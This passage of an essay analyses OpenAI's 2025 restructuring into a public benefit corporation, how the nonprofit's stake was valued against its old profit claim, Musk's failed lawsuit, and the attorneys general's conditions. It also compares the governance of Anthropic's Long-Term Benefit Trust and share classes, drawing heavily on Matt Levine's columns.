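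Levine's *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* appeared the day after the May announcement. The plan left the nonprofit in control at the top of his three-part model and simplified the profit claims at the bottom. Altman wrote in the accompanying letter that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Competition makes huge profits less likely, which lowers the value of the charity's claim on them but doesn't make it worthless. An investor who expected profits to stay below the caps would have had little to gain from removing them.

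The AMD deal of 6 October 2025 gives an idea of how much money OpenAI needed. OpenAI agreed to take six gigawatts' worth of chips from Advanced Micro Devices, and AMD's shares rose about 29% by noon, adding some $78 billion to its market value. In *OpenAI Is Good at Deals*, Levine (2025) imagines AMD quoting OpenAI a price of exactly $78 billion for the chips. The real contract let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom*. At that day's price the shares would have been worth about $34 billion if OpenAI earned them all, so AMD's shareholders were helping to finance AMD's customer. The shares would cover only part of the bill. Including an earlier agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI and its partners had committed to 16 gigawatts of computing power, which The Daily Star costed at $800 billion.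 A company that has to keep raising sums like that needs a security that investors can price quickly, and a share of whatever remained after Microsoft's 49% layer was hard to price.

### God, advertising and the middle of the waterfall

The capped structure had suited a company with an unusual plan for making money. *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025) starts with a 2019 interview in which Altman said OpenAI had "no idea" how it might one day generate revenue. The audience laughed when he said the company would build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to earn investors a return. Levine later shortened the plan to "We will create God and then ask it for money" in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (2025).

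By October 2025 OpenAI was apparently getting into advertising, shopping commissions and pornography. Levine joked that a language model trained on the internet would come up with these businesses. On 1 December OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which one of its investors had set up to start and buy companies that could benefit from AI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) explained that OpenAI would place teams inside those companies, starting with accounting and IT services.

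The nonprofit's claim would pay well only if AGI brought in trillions of dollars. Advertising and accounting software might produce a very large business that still earns less than $360 billion in its lifetime, and in that case the nonprofit would do better with ordinary shares. OpenAI was still pursuing AGI, but the new products made the middle of the waterfall, where the nonprofit got 2%, look like a real possibility.

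### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The operating company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new corporation, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, worth about $135 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. The restructuring removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to everything above them.

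Microsoft and the Foundation ended up with almost equal stakes. Under Levine's waterfall, they would receive equal amounts if lifetime profits were about $404 billion. At $500 billion, the valuation implied by the Foundation's stake, Microsoft would still get $137.5 billion and the Foundation about $233 billion. The actual split is what one would expect if Microsoft had won part of the argument about forecasts, or if its actual cap was higher than Levine supposed.

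The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares under stated conditions. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The warrant restores some of the nonprofit's old claim to the gains from extreme success, but only after a long wait. *Our structure* doesn't say how many shares the warrant covers.

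Besides its stock, Microsoft received a share of OpenAI's revenue, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%. OpenAI paid this before there was any profit to divide, so it reduced what every shareholder, including the Foundation, could receive. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

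### The end of the AGI clause

The October agreement also changed the AGI clause, which had let OpenAI's board decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Willison's history includes a report that a 2023 agreement had defined AGI as systems able to generate the full profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That definition made the clause much less of a threat to Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI had technology capable of paying it in full.

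From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share would continue until the panel verified AGI.

Those terms lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", so they no longer depend on anyone's definition of AGI. Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force. If so, the charity's board no longer has a contractual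 way to cut Microsoft off.

### Did the charity lose $250 billion?

Mowshowitz, who had compiled the facts of the 2023 crisis, argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the Foundation had been robbed of over $250 billion. He relied partly on Levine's $272 billion threshold, reasoning that if OpenAI could go public at $1 trillion, as its reported plans suggested, most of its value lay above the caps and belonged to the charity.

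A loss that large is possible under Levine's assumptions. The nonprofit's old claim exceeds a flat 26% share by about $103 billion if OpenAI's lifetime profits are $500 billion, by $250 billion if they are about $700 billion, and by more than $470 billion if they are $1 trillion.

Using a single forecast also understates the old claim's value. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of earning nothing or $1 trillion. A flat 26% of its expected $500 billion in profits is worth $130 billion. The old claim pays nothing half the time and $733 billion the other half, for an average of about $367 billion. The charity had something like a call option, a right to gains above a set level, which becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread out. Mowshowitz similarly called OpenAI a bet on extreme upside. He quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who applied the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions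 about AGI and valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft's share of that under the old terms would have been below 1%.

The weak point is the $272 billion threshold, which Mowshowitz treats as Levine's estimate, though Levine had chosen the cap behind it to illustrate a calculation. The reported $100 billion total would lower the threshold and increase the loss, while uncapped shares and caps that rose every year would reduce the loss. The old claim was also worth less because the charity would have collected most of its money last. At a 10% annual discount rate, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 15 cents today. On Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, the economist Luigi Zingales called the original limit of 100 times "almost infinite return", though later investors had accepted much lower limits.

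OpenAI defended the change by arguing that an ordinary share of a better-funded company would be worth more to the mission. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stressed that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it might have waited decades for money or received very little. If conventional stock lets OpenAI raise more and grow faster, a smaller share could also be worth more in dollars.

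For the Foundation to break even, the new OpenAI has to earn about $900 billion if the old one would have earned $500 billion. If the old one would have earned $1 trillion, the new one has to earn about $2.8 trillion, before counting the warrant or any dilution from selling new shares. The defence is therefore strongest if the capped company would have run short of money and fallen behind its competitors. SoftBank's conditions are some evidence for that, but an investor that demands better terms might still have accepted the old ones.

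The Foundation's wealth has grown since then. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes its tax filing, obtained by the New York Times, which lists $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. The Foundation started that year with about $14 million on hand. This growth doesn't settle the dispute with Mowshowitz, because a more valuable OpenAI would also have made the old claim more valuable. Under the old terms, the charity would have gained up to a dollar from each extra dollar of profit above the caps, and it now gains about 26 cents.

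One practical advantage of ordinary shares is that the Foundation can sell them. OpenAI confidentially filed for a public share offering in June 2026, though Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had not decided on timing. Even if the Foundation sold its whole 26% stake, a special Class N share would let it keep control of OpenAI's board, as Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

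## Who else can hold an AI lab to its mission

The Foundation can still appoint and dismiss OpenAI's directors, much as the old nonprofit could in 2023, but that power wasn't enough to keep Altman out then. Other people also claim some ability to enforce a lab's mission when its board can't or won't, and Musk tried to do so as a donor.

### A donor in court

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He claimed this breached a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated property for the charitable purpose it was given for. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. That payment could have exceeded the value of the Foundation's stake at the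 restructuring. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

A rich donor can afford years of litigation and may care more about the gift than any official does. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo warned the jury that if OpenAI's founders were not liable, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money.

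OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that the money had come with no strings attached, so Musk had no charitable trust to enforce. Musk testified that no contract governed his gift. A charitable trust can exist without a contract, but without one Musk had to rely on what the founders had said and written to one another. Altman disputed Musk's motives, testifying that Musk had never opposed a for-profit and had at first demanded a 90% stake in it, as DW reported.

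On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that they found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the findings, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Loses Case Against Sam Altman Over OpenAI’s Overhaul* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed.

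The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Musk's gift had created a trust. Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

The time limit is a serious obstacle for any donor who wants to hold a charity to its mission. By August 2021 OpenAI had taken outside investment, but it had not released ChatGPT and its profit caps were still in place. A donor who sued then could have shown little harm, and one who waited for more evidence risked running out of time. This makes it hard for donor lawsuits to catch a charity that drifts from its purpose gradually. Musk was also a competitor, which made it easy to doubt that he was suing for the charity's sake.

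### The attorneys general

California law gives the state's attorney general, who sues on the public's behalf, ten years to bring a case over charitable assets. Both Delaware, where OpenAI has its legal home, and California, where it does most of its work, reviewed the 2025 restructuring. That October their attorneys general, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, let it proceed after OpenAI agreed to conditions on how it would govern itself:

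- On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
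- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The safety condition is unusually strict. A public benefit corporation's directors normally balance profit against purpose, which lets them defend almost any reasonable compromise. Here they are not allowed to balance the two once they recognise a decision as a matter of safety. Holding back a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but a launch date that leaves testers two weeks instead of six is a less obvious case, and the directors will usually make that judgment. The rule about separate directors matters for a similar reason, because a Foundation board made up entirely of the company's directors would be supervising itself.

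Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the Not For Private Gain campaign, had warned before the deal that shareholders would replace public enforcers. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its interests properly. They need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. OpenAI raised money at an $852 billion valuation in March 2026, so a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion. The Foundation has enough shares to sue, but it also chose the directors. The other large shareholders are investors, who have little reason to sue the directors for putting profit ahead of the mission.

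A stock market listing would make suing much cheaper, since anyone with $2 million could buy enough shares to sue. But a small shareholder would still have to show that the directors had broken a duty that leaves them wide discretion.

Not For Private Gain concluded that the October conditions had improved the deal. The conditions answer part of Whitmer's objection, because the attorneys general now have specific promises from OpenAI to enforce, and the charity keeps its control. However, the attorneys general would still have to find out that OpenAI had broken a promise, then spend scarce money fighting one of the world's most valuable companies. They could also agree to looser terms. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them for changes because its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

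### Staff who can leave

Employees see problems long before an attorney general does. An essay from the think tank Brookings argues that a few committed employees can influence how a lab develops AI, because building anything new takes many people. It concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Leaders control the budgets, and when somebody resigns in frustration, another person with similar ideas often takes the job.

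Former employees can at least warn the public, if they are free to speak. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and warned in its paperwork that those who refused could lose their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released former employees from the restriction.

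That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Levine (2024) opened his column *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs* with his old joke about "the easiest lucrative job in finance". In the joke, you join a hedge fund and sign an agreement not to disclose its secrets "unless required by law". You take the agreement home, circle that sentence in red and send it to the SEC, which fines the fund $10 million and gives you $3 million.

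The joke works because the law is almost that generous. SEC rules forbid companies to impede employees from reporting possible violations, and an employee whose report leads to a large penalty can receive 10% to 30% of it. Levine's imaginary whistleblower gets the maximum. But the SEC protects investors, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has a case to bring to it only if the company has also broken securities law, for example by misleading shareholders about the danger. The award would be for reporting that violation, and the company could still sell the model.

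Researchers who lose faith in a lab can also start another one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do this in 2021. In June 2024 Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build a single product and shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. Levine wrote that OpenAI had begun as an attempt to build AGI safely without such pressure, and that "every once in a while it shoots out a new AI firm" to escape the pressure there.

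Researchers who leave to start a new lab can work under rules they prefer, but they soon need money for computers, as OpenAI did. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its founding. The old lab keeps its models and customers but loses some of the people most likely to object to what it does next. If enough cautious researchers leave, the staff as a whole will become more comfortable with the company's direction.

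Levine (2025) described the bargaining power of researchers in *The Perfect AI Startup*. He wrote that a big AI lab has two important sources of value: the AI it is building, which probably loses money now but might make "a gajillion dollars" later, and its researchers, who have a market value of perhaps $10 million each, or much more if they are good. A hundred of them would be worth $1 billion, and California does not let employers enforce clauses that stop staff from joining a competitor.

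Other labs pay that price for skill regardless of a researcher's views on safety, so the power to leave protects employees' pay much more reliably than it protects the mission. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used that power against the board that was supposed to guard the mission. In the 2024 dispute, employees won back the right to speak, but their complaint was simple and embarrassing, and the company could resolve it without halting a product. To stop a dangerous release by threatening to quit, a large share of the staff would have to act quickly and against their own financial interests.

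### Founders who distrust shareholders

In his column of 16 June 2026, *AI Builds Some Pyramids*, Levine wrote that the founders of AI companies highly value keeping control. He thought this was partly because all tech founders love control, and partly because AI founders think their technology is uniquely powerful and dangerous and don't want it to end up in "the wrong (BlackRock's) hands". BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, votes on behalf of millions of ordinary savers. Levine quoted Musk, who did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of ISS, a firm that tells big investors how to vote.

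Founders can act faster than trustees, know the technology and don't need to worry about a takeover. But a founder who sincerely fears misuse and one who simply likes being in charge will ask for the same voting rights. Nobody can tell them apart until the mission becomes expensive, when the founder already controls the vote.

Shareholders without votes have to rely on persuasion. In Bloomberg's *Money Stuff* of 1 April 2026, Levine discussed Snap, the owner of Snapchat, whose public shareholders have no vote. An activist investor with about 2.5% of the company published a letter asking for layoffs and other changes, and the shares rose as much as 13%. Levine theorized that directors want other professionals to respect them, so a public letter about a falling share price is embarrassing "at the club". He added that Snap had trailed the Nasdaq index by 444 percentage points since it went public,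 which suggests that embarrassment has a limited effect. A safety campaigner could also embarrass a founder, but would have no public share price to point to.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives power to both founders and trustees. It went public in November 2026, raising almost $120 billion in the offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. It is a public benefit corporation with five classes of stock, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

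| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
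| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. (Class N means nearly the opposite at Anthropic of what it means at OpenAI, where the Foundation's special Class N share controls the board.) Like OpenAI's investors in 2023, Anthropic's public shareholders have little power. Anthropic warned them in its filing that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

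Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" members, and the argument for the trust is that they would not get richer if the company released a model too early. Levine defended OpenAI's part-time directors on similar grounds in 2023. The trust currently has four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

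The trustees can't block a model release themselves, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's committee can. The filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and they can choose directors who might act. Their own seats are secure, because they elect their successors by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, they must notify the board's nominating committee before making appointments, and that committee includes Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei.

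A group that picks its own members and answers to no shareholder could also go wrong, so it matters who can remove it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. By June 2026, Fried and Reiter, who saw the same conflict at both companies, were arguing that Anthropic had the better model. Fortune explained that the key difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust. This gives investors a way out if the trustees become unreasonable, but critics see it as a way to remove trustees who do their job.

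Anthropic's charter made this harder than it sounds, at least before the public offering. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found that converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust itself and of large majorities of several classes of shareholder. The author inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

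If he is right, a repeat of November 2023 would be difficult for the trustees. The four directors they elected could validly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because they would outnumber the other three. But Anthropic's employees could then threaten to leave, which was the only way OpenAI's employees could fight their board, and they could also join the founders in a vote against the trust.

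Anthropic's directors would be in a stronger financial position than OpenAI's board, which was waiting for instalments from Microsoft. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, against some $71 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, so investors could not quickly leave it short of money. Suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and equipment that their non-voting shares do not. Zinner noted that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

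The trustees are now strongest when the founders agree with them, but that should change as the founders leave. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all their elected directors at once. The trust would still choose the majority of the board.

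### How Levine jokes about doom

In his jokes about AI, Levine usually grants that it might transform the world and then asks who gets paid. In May 2023, in another remark that Willison saved, he advised companies to warn their shareholders that AI might hurt the business, because if it did and they hadn't, "you're gonna get sued". In *No SpaceX in the S&P*, Levine (2026) imagined robots running the factories, the corporate strategy and the hedge funds, "just robots all the way down", with the profits and wages going to whoever owned the robots. The laboratory in *The Perfect AI Startup* spends investors' cash "to build God, which would be valuable if you succeed", and the obvious way to fail is to run out of cash. In these pieces Levine doesn't explain how an AI might cause a catastrophe or how likely one is. He was most serious in November 2023, when he defended a board's right to destroy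 an unsafe laboratory, an argument that makes sense only if the danger might be real.
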